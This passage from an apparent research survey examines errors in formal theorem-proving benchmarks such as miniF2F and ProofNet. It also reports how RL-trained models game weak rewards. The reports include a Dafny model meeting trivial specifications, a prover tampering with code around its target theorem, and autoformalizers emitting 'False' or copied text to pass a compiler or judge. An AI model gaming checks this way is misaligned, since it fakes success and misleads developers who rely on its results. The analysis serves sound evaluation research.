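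In *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for an autoformalizer. They started from about 256,000 informal problems and had another model write 16 formal versions of each. They selected one version per problem by majority vote, then asked a language model to remove any that were oversimplified or had contradictory conditions, which left about 183,000. When they skipped the language model's filter, the trained autoformalizer performed about as well but needed more data, so the bad statements were wasted data but apparently did little other harm.

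The argument is weaker for vacuous statements than for weakened or disproved ones. Proving a weakened theorem or finding a counterexample takes some mathematics, but looking for a contradiction between the hypotheses is usually a waste of time on a faithful statement. The prover can read the hypotheses, so it might learn to do this only where it works, or it might learn to try it everywhere. One could find out by training two copies of a prover, one with vacuous statements in its data and one without, and counting how often each looks for contradictions in faithful statements.

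### Observed exploitation of weak specifications

The clearest case of a model learning to exploit bad formal statements comes from program verification. For his MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In each task, the model must write a program that satisfies a given formal specification. The specification corresponds to the formal statement S, and the program to the proof p.

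During training, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then read the model's answers to the five held-out tasks that the training software had logged. The specification for a problem about packing cowbells required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0. The specification for a problem about the area of a farm contained a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called that function. Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier was right to accept them. The model's answers to the logged tasks also became short and changed less and less as training went on.

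In Lean terms, the cowbell specification is a weakened statement. The farm specification resembles a "determine" problem whose formal version reveals the answer. The held-out tasks could not expose either fault, because they came from the same source as the training tasks and had the same kinds of defect. A model that learned to exploit weak specifications would score better on both the training and held-out tasks.

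Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from exploits. Tan's next run does not show this either. He had a language model rate a larger collection of Dafny tasks for faithfulness, leaked solutions and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334. On these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The lower reward has several possible causes, because the filter had removed easy tasks along with faulty ones and the model being trained had to give its answers in a new format.

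Among theorem provers, the best-documented exploitation during training involved the checker, not the statements. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the pass rate on training problems rose sharply around step 80. The developers found that their checks confirmed the target theorem but let the model edit the code around it, which it had learned to exploit. At step 100, 1,003 of 1,024 sample proofs compiled, but only 286 passed a stricter check. The developers repaired the reward and resumed training from step 80. By step 96 of the resumed run, 715 proofs compiled and 499 passed the stricter check.

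This case shows how fast group-relative training can spread a trick once it appears in a few attempts. But the stricter check tests for tampering, so it would not help against misformalization.

Provers take easy routes when a statement allows them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention that Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic, solved Erdős Problem 124 in a weaker form than Erdős had intended, and that nobody had noticed the mistake until the trivial proof appeared. This example isn't evidence that training on weak statements taught Aristotle to look for them.

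### Rewarding a model for the statement it writes

An autoformalizer's position is different, because it chooses S. Suppose its reward were 1 whenever a prover could prove its statement. Then it could answer every problem in the same way:

```
theorem solution : True := by trivial
```

The autoformalizer's task is to state the right theorem, so a correct proof of the wrong theorem is still a failure. Because this reward would train the autoformalizer to get the theorem wrong, developers add a signal meant to measure how faithful the formal statement is to the original.

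#### A compiler and a judge

FormaRL gives a statement a reward of 1 if it compiles and a language model judges it faithful to the problem, and 0 otherwise. The training set was 859 problems from miniF2F and ProofNet, without their human translations into formal statements. Training raised the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's statements that passed both checks on ProofNet from 4.04% to 26.15%, with one attempt per problem.

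Huang and colleagues then removed each check in turn and tested the resulting models on ProofNet. Without the judge, the model soon learned to give the same simple statement for every problem. For an exercise in complex analysis, it wrote:

```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

The theorem's name sounds relevant, but its statement is just `False`. It can't be proved, but it compiles with the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof. All of this model's statements compiled, and the judge accepted none. FormaRL also omits the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have sped up the collapse.

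Without the compiler, the model learned to copy English text from the problem into its answer. The judge accepted 74.66% of these answers, but only 0.27% compiled, and none passed both checks. Both observed kinds of exploitation show that neither signal is enough by itself.

Whether a model can exploit the two signals together is harder to tell. The same exercise asks for a proof that a holomorphic function f on an open set is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The paper prints a typical answer from a model trained with both checks, and its first hypothesis begins:

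```
∀ (z : ℂ), ∀ (U : Set ℂ), IsOpen U ∧ ...
```

This requires every set of complex numbers to be open. A set with a single point is not open, so the hypothesis can never hold and the theorem is vacuous. The translator should have written "if U is open, then" instead of "U is open, and". The hypothesis about the imaginary part is also wrong, because it requires only that f(z) and f(w) have the same imaginary part whenever f(z) = f(w), which is true of any function. The statement looks like complex analysis, so a hurried judge could easily accept it.

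Huang and colleagues checked whether their model exploited the judge by reviewing 100 statements by hand from each of two autoformalizers. Among the statements that compiled from their own model, trained with FormaRL, they found 38.8% correct, while a model judge rated 50.4% correct. For an autoformalizer not trained with FormaRL, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge overestimated accuracy by about 12 points in both cases, so training against a judge had not visibly widened the gap. They conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking.

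That seems fair, within limits. A sample of 100 could easily miss a change of a few points. The evaluation also used a different judge (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) from the one in training (DeepSeek-V3), so a trick that fooled only DeepSeek-V3 would not have raised the evaluation score. If the samples are representative, at least 23% of what the judge accepted from the FormaRL model was wrong. If a developer used these statements to train a prover, its training set would include the errors.

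Another experiment in the paper suggests that the results may depend on the judge. The researchers trained a second model with the weaker Qwen judge, which they also used for evaluation. On uproof, their own collection of undergraduate problems, this model did better than the DeepSeek-trained model with one attempt per problem (11.7% against 9.6%) but worse with 16 (31.3% against 33.6%). Its advantage at one attempt might come from fitting what the judge accepts, or from writing better Lean, since more of its statements compiled.

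Reinforcement learning can be expected to exploit even a good judge, because it samples many candidates for every problem and reinforces whatever the judge accepts. Huang and colleagues estimate that the Qwen judge rejects 92% of deliberately wrong translations of miniF2F problems. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it rejects eight wrong translations in a row is 0.92⁸, or about one half. For ProofNet problems, where the estimated rejection rate is 80%, the chance is about one in six. This prediction is based on the judge's error rate and doesn't assume that the model is trying to deceive the judge.

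#### Adding a prover's verdict

Mathesis also uses the compiler and a judge, but adds their verdicts. A statement gets one point if it compiles and another if the judge considers it appropriate. The difference from FormaRL matters most on hard problems. Suppose that seven of eight candidates fail both checks and the eighth is the statement "True", which compiles but fails the judge. FormaRL gives all eight a reward of 0, so there is no update. Mathesis gives the trivial statement one point, and its advantage is 2.65. A faithful statement would get two points, so the trivial one scores highest only when the group has nothing better. This weakness follows from the formula, but Yu and colleagues don't report having seen it.

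They then add a second stage of training in which a prover attempts the statements that pass the checks, and the autoformalizer learns to prefer those the prover could prove. This works well against false statements. For example, one translation in the paper has the wrong range of summation, which made the theorem unprovable. The prover would fail on it, and the autoformalizer would learn to avoid it.

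Against weakened statements, the preference works in the wrong direction. Another of the paper's examples comes from the earlier Kimina-Autoformalizer. The problem is to prove that a certain sequence is arithmetic, and the formal statement includes that as a hypothesis:

```
(ha : ∃ d, ∀ n, a (n + 1) = a n + d)
```

The conclusion is the same formula. If the judge missed this, the prover would succeed at once, and the second stage would reward the mistake.

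The measurements don't show that this happened. After the second stage, the share of statements that passed both the compiler and LeanScorer, the paper's test of faithfulness, rose from 69% to 79% on miniF2F and from 45% to 50% on Gaokao-Formal, a set of 488 problems from China's university entrance exam. But LeanScorer also relies on a language model and may miss the same faults the judge missed.

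On Gaokao-Formal, the Mathesis prover proved 18.0% of the problems when the autoformalizer wrote the statements and 13.7% when human experts did. Three other provers also did better with the machine's statements. On miniF2F, three of the four provers did better with the human statements, and the fourth did equally well with both. Yu and colleagues suggest that the human statements in Gaokao-Formal spell out every condition in a style that is rare in the provers' training data, and that LeanScorer may have accepted some wrong statements. A preference for easier theorems is another possibility, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Mathesis prover already did better with the machine's statements before the second stage (15.6%). Comparing the proved statements with the original problems would show how many were too weak.

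Yu and colleagues observed that both Kimina-Autoformalizer and their own model sometimes wrote trivial theorems, which listed the content of the problem and then concluded with "True". LeanScorer occasionally accepted these because they contained all of the problem's conditions and conclusions. The researchers excluded such statements from the results for the complete system. Kimina-Autoformalizer was never trained on the Mathesis reward, so this behavior can arise without that reward, but a judge that accepts such statements will reinforce the behavior.

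A similar doubt applies to any system that writes the statements it is tested on. The LongCat-Flash-Prover team checked the official statements of their benchmarks for faithfulness and replaced the inconsistent ones with translations by their own model. This improves the test if the replacements are faithful, but makes the score too high if some are too weak.

#### Comparing with a human translation

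StepFun-Formalizer rewards the model only if Lean can derive the model's statement from a human-written reference statement, and the reference from the model's statement, by a short automatic proof. This reward doesn't depend on the judge or the prover's preferences. The trivial statement "True" gets no reward because, although it follows from anything, a substantial theorem does not follow from it by a short proof. A statement that drops half of the conclusion also gets no reward, unless the missing half is easy enough for the automatic proof to fill in.

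Somebody must first write the reference statements, and the reward is only as accurate as those statements. Wu and colleagues took most of their human-written statements from existing theorem-proving datasets. If a reference statement omits a hypothesis, a model that restores it will probably earn 0, because the short proof has to work in both directions. A model that makes the same omission will earn 1. This is also a prediction, but it would only require the model to learn from its examples.

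## Errors found in miniF2F

miniF2F is one of the most widely used tests of AI provers. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, introduced it as a common benchmark for provers working in different proof assistants. Of its 488 problems, 160 come from competitions: 40 from the IMO, and 30 and 90 from two American contests, the AIME and the AMC. Another 260 come from MATH, a dataset of exercises in ordinary language, and the remaining 68 are mostly course material. Half of the problems form a test set and half a validation set, with the same mix in each. People wrote all the formal statements by hand, at about 15 minutes each.

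In 2021 the best prover in the miniF2F paper solved 29.2% of the test problems in Lean, with eight attempts at each. Jiang and colleagues list a later system, Seed-Prover, as solving 243 of the 244. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) compared four recent provers and found that all four solved the same 83.2% of the test set, which leaves about 41 problems on which they could differ. With so few problems separating strong provers, a handful of faulty statements can change their ranking.

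### How the copies diverged

Zheng and Polu's team froze the first release as version 1, promised to change its statements only to fix errors, and asked researchers to cite the version they used. But after Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, several groups translated the benchmark and repaired it independently. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that papers often do not specify which copy they used.

miniF2F has several overlapping versions. Two Lean 4 translations are listed in Reservoir, Lean's package index, under the same name, *miniF2F-lean4*. Kaiyu Yang's carries a warning that it is not regularly maintained. The other derives from a copy at Facebook Research instead of the OpenAI original. Harmonic's version has 485 problems and its own division into training and test sets, and somebody else distributes the same statements with the original division.

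Reservoir's *MiniF2F* page describes Google DeepMind's fork, the version used to test AlphaProof. The fork's maintainers added the English text of each problem to make misformalizations easier to spot. They removed all the false statements they knew of and strengthened many others that were weaker than the English.

The developers of Kimina-Prover, introduced in *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025), made another corrected copy of miniF2F. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025), they repaired five statements whose errors had made them unprovable. Other developers then used the Kimina version for their own tests.

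### What the audit found

Ospanov and colleagues audited all 488 miniF2F problems by hand and found that the formal and informal statements did not match in more than half. They changed over 300 Lean statements and released the result as miniF2F-v2.

There were more changes than serious faults. The audit's tables list 16 unprovable statements, 88 "simplified" ones and 81 "excessively simplified" ones. These 185 statements are 38% of the benchmark, close to the paper's estimate that about 40% of the formal statements contained an error. Many of the other changes presumably restored the wording of the original competitions.

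One of the unprovable statements is about cube roots. The problem gives a real number r with ∛r + 1/∛r = 3 and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The translator wrote the cube root as `r^(1/3:ℝ)`. For negative numbers, Mathlib defines such powers by way of the complex numbers, so the "cube root" of −8 is 1 instead of −2. This lets in an unwanted solution:

1. Let r = −(3 + √5)³, which is about −143.6.
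2. Mathlib's value for `r^(1/3:ℝ)` is then (3 + √5)/2, and its reciprocal is (3 − √5)/2.
3. These add up to 3, so r satisfies the hypothesis.
4. But r is negative, so r³ + 1/r³ is negative too and cannot be 5778.

The auditors proved in Lean that the statement fails for a negative r. Their corrected version defines a root function that agrees with the school definition, and Kimina-Prover then solved the problem.

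Thirteen of the 16 unprovable statements are in the test set, so a prover could validly solve at most 231 of the 244 test problems (94.7%) in the audited copy. Seed-Prover's 99.6% and LongCat-Flash-Prover's 97.1% are possible only on copies where some of these statements were repaired or replaced.

The other two categories involve more judgement. A 1990 AIME problem asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. The original formal statement assumes that the three denominators are not zero. Ospanov and colleagues classed this as a simplification and deleted the assumptions, because the English text does not mention them. The original was arguably more faithful, because on paper a value of x that makes a denominator zero is not a solution, so the assumptions only state what a contestant takes for granted. Without them, the prover has to rule out extra cases that exist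 only because Lean defines 1/0 as 0.

One problem labelled "excessively simplified" is to find the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original statement uses coordinates (a, b) and (c, d) for the points, and assumes that both satisfy both equations and that a ≠ c. The corrected statement defines the curve and the line as sets of points in the plane and takes their intersection. The corrected version is closer to the English and harder for a prover, but most students would begin by writing down the equations in the original. Other researchers might well have put fewer problems in this category.

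### One problem in three versions

miniF2F-v2 comes in two forms. In v2s, where s stands for "simplified", the formal and informal statements match and both may contain the answer. In v2c, where c stands for "competition", the IMO and AMC problems have their original wording, and the prover has to find the answer as well as prove it.

A question from the 2021 AMC shows the difference. It asks for the value of

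> log₂80 / log₄₀2 − log₂160 / log₂₀2

and offers five choices, of which 2 is correct. The original formal statement, or v1, and the two corrected ones differ in how they write the logarithms and in what the prover has to show:

| Version | How log₂80 appears | What the prover must show |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | `Real.log 80 / Real.log 2` | The expression equals 2 |
| v2s | `Real.logb 2 80` | The expression equals 2 |
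| v2c | `Real.logb 2 80` | The expression equals 2, 4, 6, 30 or 32 |

`Real.log` is the natural logarithm, so in v1 the translator has already converted the other bases to it. `Real.logb` takes the base as its first argument, so v2s and v2c can keep the bases from the AMC problem. v2c also replaces the single answer with a list.

The third version, as the paper prints it, has its own error. Its Lean list contains only one of the AMC's choices, 2, and omits the others, which include 0, 1 and log₂5. The theorem is still provable because the list includes the correct answer, but it does not match the informal statement beside it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also used automatic checks to certify a few faults in both corrected versions.

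Logically, v2c is the weakest of the three, because "X is 2" implies "X is 2 or 4 or 6 or 30 or 32". A proof of v2s becomes a proof of v2c with one more line. In practice, v2c is harder only if the prover has trouble working out which of the five values to prove.

### Two ways of counting a solved problem

Ospanov and colleagues tested how well an AI system would do on the competition problems, working alone from the English text. They combined two autoformalizers with five provers. The autoformalizer produced up to 128 translations of each problem, and the prover made up to 32 attempts at a proof. Human experts then compared the theorem the system had proved with the original problem.

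They scored the results by two rules. Under the lenient rule, any proof that Lean accepts earns credit, which is also how the formal reward works. Under the strict "Olympiad" rule, a proof of an excessively simplified statement earns nothing, though a merely simplified one still earns full credit. These are the test-set results for Kimina-Autoformalizer with the prover that the paper calls Goedel-V2-7B:

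| Version | Lenient score | Strict score | Problems that lose credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 77.5% | 49.2% | 69 |
| v2s | 74.2% | 69.7% | 11 |
| v2c | 65.6% | 61.5% | 10 |

On the original benchmark, the system gets credit for 189 of the 244 problems under the lenient rule. But 69 of those proofs, more than a third, are of theorems that the experts considered far too easy.

Correcting the benchmark lowers the lenient score and raises the strict one. The models are the same throughout, so the higher strict score does not reflect better mathematical ability. From v1 to v2s, the number of accepted proofs falls by 8, but the number that lose credit under the strict score falls by 58, so the strict score rises by 50 proofs. The strict score rises for all ten combinations of autoformalizer and prover, on both corrected versions and on both halves of the benchmark.

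Part of this gain comes from clearer English. One problem, as originally worded, is to find x when the infinitely nested square root √(x + √(x + …)) equals 9. Kimina-Autoformalizer tried to translate the nested expression literally and failed. When the auditors described the expression as the limit of a sequence, the model translated the problem correctly.

Another part may come from a change in what the experts compared. If an English text asks for an answer without giving it, a translation that contains the answer makes the problem easier, and the auditors say such simplifications get no credit. In v2s they added the answer to the English text, so the same translation now counts as faithful. The strict score of 69.7% is therefore a fair measure of performance on v2s, but the system might not do as well in a competition that keeps its answers secret.

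### Gains and losses for the provers alone

The auditors also tested the provers on the benchmark's own formal statements, without an autoformalizer. All five did worse on v2s than on v1. The results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the test set show how gains and losses combine (the totals, and so the row for the remaining problems, are approximate because the paper gives them as percentages):

| Audit's label for the v1 statement | Problems | Solved in v1 | Solved in v2s |
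|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| None of these | 146 | 106 | 105 |
| All | 244 | 179 | 166 |

The prover solved five more problems after the unprovable statements were repaired, but 17 fewer after the simplifications in other statements were undone. Its overall score fell from 73.4% to 68.1%. The same kind of audit would have raised the score if the original benchmark had contained more unprovable statements and fewer simplified ones.

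The three groups explain Goedel-V2's results less well. It gained eight problems in the first group and lost four and six in the next two, a net loss of two, but its total fell from 82.0% to 74.2%, or by 19 problems. The other 17 must come from statements in which the audit found none of the three faults. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) reports a variation of only about 0.6 percentage points for its 8-billion-parameter model, presumably the same one, with the same number of attempts. On the validation set, the three groups account for Goedel-V2's whole loss.

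Some of the losses may be due more to notation than to mathematics. The auditors restored the bases in the AMC logarithm problem and report that three provers then failed on it. But Mathlib defines `Real.logb b x` as `Real.log x / Real.log b`, so replacing each `Real.logb` with its definition turns the v2s statement back into v1. A prover that can solve v1 but not v2s lacks only that routine step. A lower score for this reason is not evidence that the original problem was too easy, though it is reasonable to want provers that can take the step.

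The choice of miniF2F copy can noticeably affect a prover's score. Lin and colleagues report 84.6% for their 8-billion-parameter prover on the Kimina version, while the auditors report 82.0% for it on v1. The statements that the Kimina team repaired could account for most of this gap of about six problems.

### Three IMO problems in MathOlympiadBench

Lin and colleagues found errors in miniF2F while building their own benchmark, MathOlympiadBench, which has human-checked formal statements of 360 olympiad problems, including 158 from the IMO. When they compared the IMO problems that appear in both benchmarks, they found at least three that miniF2F states incorrectly. Two of these statements omit part of the original problem. The 1981 statement has a recurrence instead of the value f(4, 1981), and the 1983 statement has an inequality without its equality case.

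The statement in MathOlympiadBench does require the value of f(4, 1981). The answer is a tower of 1,984 twos, minus 3. This is far too large to write out, so the statement expresses it by applying "2 to the power of" 1,984 times. It also wraps the expression in a function whose only purpose is to make Lean less likely to calculate it.

The third case, Problem 2 from 1962, went wrong in a different way. Two versions of the problem are in circulation. One asks which real numbers x satisfy

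> √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2,

and the other takes the square root of the whole left-hand side first. The first has the solution −1 ≤ x < 1 − √31/8, and the second −1 ≤ x < 1 − √127/32. In miniF2F, the English text has the second version and the Lean code has the first. Each is a sensible problem, but a proof of one does not answer the other.

MathOlympiadBench repaired the mismatch by changing the English to match the Lean code, whereas Harmonic changed the Lean code instead. Two provers tested on "IMO 1962, Problem 2" may therefore have proved different theorems, even though each Lean statement matches its English version.

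miniF2F's formal statement also covers only half of the task. It says that every x satisfying the inequality lies in the interval, but not that every x in the interval satisfies the inequality. MathOlympiadBench requires both directions.

### Whether giving away the answer is an error

All these benchmarks have to decide how to formalize questions that ask for an answer rather than a proof. Zheng and colleagues stated that they formalized only the correct choice of a multiple-choice question. For "find all" problems, they supplied the answer and asked for a proof that it is correct and, if needed, the only one. They acknowledged that this sometimes makes the problem much easier, and expected it to make comparisons between people and provers unfair.

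A documented rule that applies to every problem is a convention, so it would be unreasonable to call each instance a misformalization. MathOlympiadBench and v2s follow the same convention. The convention also doesn't make problems easier in every respect. An AMC contestant only has to mark one of five choices, while a prover is given the correct choice but has to supply a full proof. Because the tasks differ, a percentage score on one is weak evidence of performance on the other.

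A problem from the 2000 AMC asks for the maximum of AMC + AM + MC + CA, where A, M and C are nonnegative integers with sum 12. The answer is 112, but the original formal statement is only that the expression is at most 112. miniF2F's convention allows the statement to include the answer, but a proof that 112 is the maximum must also show that the expression can equal 112. The statement omits this requirement, so it is weaker than the problem even by miniF2F's own standard, although the missing part is easy to prove (A = M = C = 4).

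Hiding the answer seems to make little difference to a strong prover. Given the formal statements, Goedel-V2 solved 74.2% of the test problems in v2s and 72.5% in v2c, a difference of four problems. When the system had to start from English, it solved 20 fewer problems in v2c than in v2s under the strict rule. Much of this larger gap probably comes from translation, since experts accepted 91.0% of Kimina-Autoformalizer's translations for v2s but only 75.4% for v2c.

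Hiding the answer also creates a new difficulty for the formal reward. Problem 5 from the 1997 IMO asks for all pairs of positive integers x and y with x^(y²) = y^x. The v2c statement leaves a blank for the set of solutions, which the prover must fill in:

```
abbrev imo_1997_p5_solution : Set (ℕ × ℕ) := sorry

theorem imo_1997_p5 (x y : ℕ) (h₀ : 1 ≤ x ∧ 1 ≤ y) :
  x ^ y ^ 2 = y ^ x ↔ (x, y) ∈ imo_1997_p5_solution
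```

The intended answer is the set of three pairs (1, 1), (16, 2) and (27, 3), but a prover could fill the blank with "the set of all pairs for which x^(y²) = y^x". The theorem would then be that a pair satisfies the equation exactly when it satisfies the equation, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. The kernel cannot check whether the set given counts as an answer, so somebody has to read it and decide.

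For multiple-choice questions, Zheng and colleagues had suggested writing a separate formal statement for each choice, letting the prover try all of them, and giving credit only for a proof of the correct one. The prover then has to find the answer, and the kernel can still check the result without help.

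## Errors found in ProofNet

Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built *ProofNet* to be a benchmark closer to university mathematics than miniF2F. It has 371 items, mostly exercises from popular undergraduate textbooks on analysis, linear algebra, abstract algebra and topology, with some problems from the Putnam Competition. Each item has the exercise and a proof in English, along with a formal statement, originally in Lean 3. People proficient in Lean wrote the formal statements by hand.

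Provers try to prove ProofNet's formal statements, and researchers who test autoformalizers compare a model's translations against them. A wrong statement therefore distorts the scores of both provers and autoformalizers, in different ways.

### Definitions and conventions in textbooks

Azerbayev and colleagues point out that competition problems depend on a fairly small set of elementary facts about integers, real numbers, counting and geometry. A topology exercise, by contrast, uses concepts that the textbook has built up over many pages. The translator has to find each concept in Mathlib and know exactly how Mathlib defines it. ProofNet's errors with perfect sets and inverse functions arose at this step.

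Textbooks also state some conventions once and then take them for granted. ProofNet's selection rules required self-contained exercises, which ruled out nonstandard notation and parts that build on one another. But an exercise can pass this test and still depend on a sentence from the beginning of the chapter. (The rules also excluded exercises that ask for an unknown quantity, so ProofNet largely avoids miniF2F's difficulty with statements that give away the answer.)

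The ProofNet paper has an example of this, apparently without its authors noticing. Exercise 6.16 in Axler's linear algebra textbook is to prove that a subspace U of V satisfies U^⊥ = {0} if and only if U = V. Here U^⊥ is the set of vectors orthogonal to every vector in U. The paper prints a language model's failed translation, which forgot that V needs an inner product for "orthogonal" to make sense, and comments that such implicit hypotheses are a major challenge for autoformalizers. Beside it is the human-written reference, which does give V an inner product and ends:

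```
U.orthogonal = ⊥ ↔ U = ⊤
```

The reference has its own missing hypothesis, because it lets V have infinite dimension. The theorem then fails:

1. Let V be the space of infinite sequences of real numbers whose squares have a finite sum, and let U contain the sequences with only finitely many nonzero terms.
2. If x is orthogonal to everything in U, it is orthogonal to the sequence with 1 in the nth place and 0 elsewhere, so the nth term of x is 0.
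3. This holds for every n, so x = 0 and U^⊥ = {0}.
4. But the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, … is in V and not in U, so U ≠ V.

Axler's book is mostly about finite-dimensional spaces, so its readers would assume finite dimension. A prover can't add that assumption to the formal statement, so no prover, however good, gets a reward for it.

Another of the book's conventions is that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, discuss an exercise about linear operators on an inner product space V. The exercise does not mention F, and ProofNet's statement introduces V with these assumptions:

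```
[InnerProductSpace ℂ V] [FiniteDimensional ℂ V]
```

The formal statement is written over ℂ, so it covers complex spaces but not real ones. A later correction replaces ℂ with a general F and adds `[RCLike F]`, Mathlib's way of requiring that F behave like ℝ or ℂ. ProofNet's reference for Exercise 6.16 uses an older form of the same condition, so its annotators knew how to include both cases but did not always do so.

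The complex-only version is weaker than the exercise because it omits the real case. Every operator on a nonzero finite-dimensional complex space has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the operator only multiplies by a number. An operator on a real space may have none. For example, a quarter turn of the plane moves every nonzero vector off its own line. A prover working on the complex version can therefore rely on an eigenvector existing, which is not always possible in the real case.

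Feng and colleagues also measured how much a translation depends on such background. They took 460 informal texts from five collections, including a corrected ProofNet, and matched phrases in them with the corresponding parts of the Lean code. Of the 4,982 matches, 25.5% involved the surrounding text or an unstated assumption.

The best evidence that textbook exercises are harder to translate comes from *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Experts checked human-written formal statements against the English and found errors of meaning in 16.4% of miniF2F and 38.5% of ProofNet.

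Even the sample item on the second page of the ProofNet paper is faulty. It is an exercise about groups with 312 elements, and a prover can satisfy its formal statement with p = 1. The English proof printed with it is also wrong, because it deals with a group of 351 elements and factors 351 as 3² · 13, which is 117. This second mistake does not affect the formal reward, since the kernel does not check the English proof, but it could mislead a model that is supposed to translate the proof into Lean.

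### The first systematic repair

ProofNet's move to Lean 4 prompted the first thorough review. In March 2024, *ProofNet ported in Lean 4* (Vishwakarma, 2024) announced a translation by Vishwakarma and Abhijit Chakraborty. The DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 team produced another. That November, *ProofNet fix* (Poiroux, 2024), a post on the Lean community's forum, estimated that more than 25% of the formal statements in the Lean 4 versions differed in meaning from the English. Many of the errors seemed to be in the Lean 3 original too. Poiroux had corrected the errors he found, but warned that he was not a Lean expert and might have missed some or added new ones.

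The corrected benchmark became ProofNet#. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, an earlier version of *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, describe how they made it. They started from the two Lean 4 ports and worked through three steps:

1. They read every statement.
2. They ran DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on the statements and read the proofs it found, to see whether any of them exploited a flaw that the reading had missed.
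3. They used automatic tools to search for counterexamples and for hypotheses that contradict each other.

They then repeated the sequence twice. This is worthwhile because a repair can introduce a new error, as in the FormalMATH problem about divisors, and the next search for counterexamples might catch it.

Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries, or 31.8%. They changed the formal statements but left the English as it was, so earlier human evaluations that compared an autoformalizer's output directly with the English remain valid for ProofNet#.

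The second and third steps are good at finding statements that are too easy, false or vacuous, but they are much less likely to expose the complex-only exercise. That statement is true and has no contradiction, and its proof would look like ordinary linear algebra, so only a reader who remembers Axler's convention would object.

### The "Ground False" audit

An and colleagues (2026) gave a harsher assessment in *Ground False*. They audited 367 ProofNet statements and found 104 (28%) mathematically false. Another 100 (27%) were not false but did not mean the same thing as the original exercise. In total, 204 statements (56%) were unfaithful and 163 passed.

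The paper also criticizes benchmarks in general. They usually come without formal proofs of their statements, so nobody has shown that the statements can be proved. Usually only a benchmark's creators have judged whether its statements are faithful, and other experts might disagree with them.

An and colleagues classify the errors along three axes: provability, logical strength and root cause. Four ProofNet exercises show why a single axis would not be enough:

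| Exercise | Provability | Strength compared with the source | Root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axler 6.16, orthogonal complements | False | Stronger | Finite dimension missing |
| Axler 3.8, a subspace with the same image | Provable | Stronger | Finite dimension missing |
| Rudin 2.28, perfect sets | Provable | Weaker | Wrong definition |
| Operators on complex spaces only | Provable | Weaker | Real numbers left out |

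The two Axler exercises are missing the same hypothesis, so a maintainer who knew only about that omission could not tell which exercise was lowering provers' scores.

The team corrected the benchmark by combining Lean checks of whether statements can be proved, a language model that judged faithfulness, and human review. The corrected benchmark, ProofNet-Verified, includes the fixed version of the exercise on inner product spaces.

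The three parts of this pipeline provide different kinds of evidence. A formal disproof proves that a statement is false, but judging a true statement unfaithful depends on how someone reads the English. The count of 104 false statements is therefore more reliable than the count of 100 others, which may include harmless generalizations like Axler 3.8 as well as trivial statements like the one on perfect sets. These counts do not show that 56% of ProofNet is useless for training or testing provers.

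An and colleagues applied the same pipeline to six other benchmarks and found that the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%. They attribute most of this spread to how each benchmark's makers selected and checked statements. ProofNet is near the high end of the range, so the difficulty of textbook mathematics probably only partly explains its errors.

### Why the counts differ

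The three reviews of ProofNet give very different totals. The middle figure in the table is calculated from Chen and colleagues' percentage.

| Review | Statements | Judged wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poiroux and colleagues | 371 | 118 | 31.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 371 | 143 | 38.5% |
| An and colleagues | 367 | 204 | 55.6% |

Differences between the copies the reviewers read seem to explain little of the gap between their counts. An audit of ProofNet# should find far fewer mistakes than an audit of the text it corrected, but both audits appear to have covered uncorrected text. Poiroux and colleagues counted errors in the Lean 4 ports, which they describe as direct translations of the original with minimal changes. Feng and colleagues report that the complex-only statement corrected in ProofNet-Verified was the one released with ProofNet, which suggests that the 2026 audit also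 used uncorrected text. Differences between the ports may still account for a few statements. The four statements that An and colleagues did not count hardly matter, since the share would be 55% or 56% of all 371 whether those four were right or wrong.

An and colleagues rejected 204 statements, of which 104 were false and 100 were unfaithful but not false. The first team had found only 118 mistakes, so if both teams started from essentially the same text, at least 86 of the rejected statements had passed the first review.

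Better tools probably explain some of this. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 dates from August 2024 and is weak by the standards of 2026, and a prover can't reveal a flaw in a statement through a proof it fails to find. The automatic counterexample search tries concrete values. This works well for claims about integers, but it can't check all metric spaces or find the infinite-dimensional space that refutes Exercise 6.16. A stronger prover can construct such a counterexample.

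The reviewers' standards matter at least as much. Someone who asks whether a statement is a sensible version of the exercise may accept the complex-only theorem, while someone who checks each condition against the book will reject it. Standards differed so much on miniF2F that Chen and colleagues found errors in 16.4% of its statements, or about 80, whereas Ospanov and colleagues had faulted 185.

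While testing autoformalizers, Poiroux and colleagues collected 3,752 machine-written translations of ProofNet exercises and labelled each by hand as correct or incorrect. *SemantEq* (2026), which introduces a tool for comparing formal statements, rechecks the test portion by a stricter standard, requiring each translation to be equivalent to the reference statement. The reviewers changed 102 labels, all from equivalent to non-equivalent.

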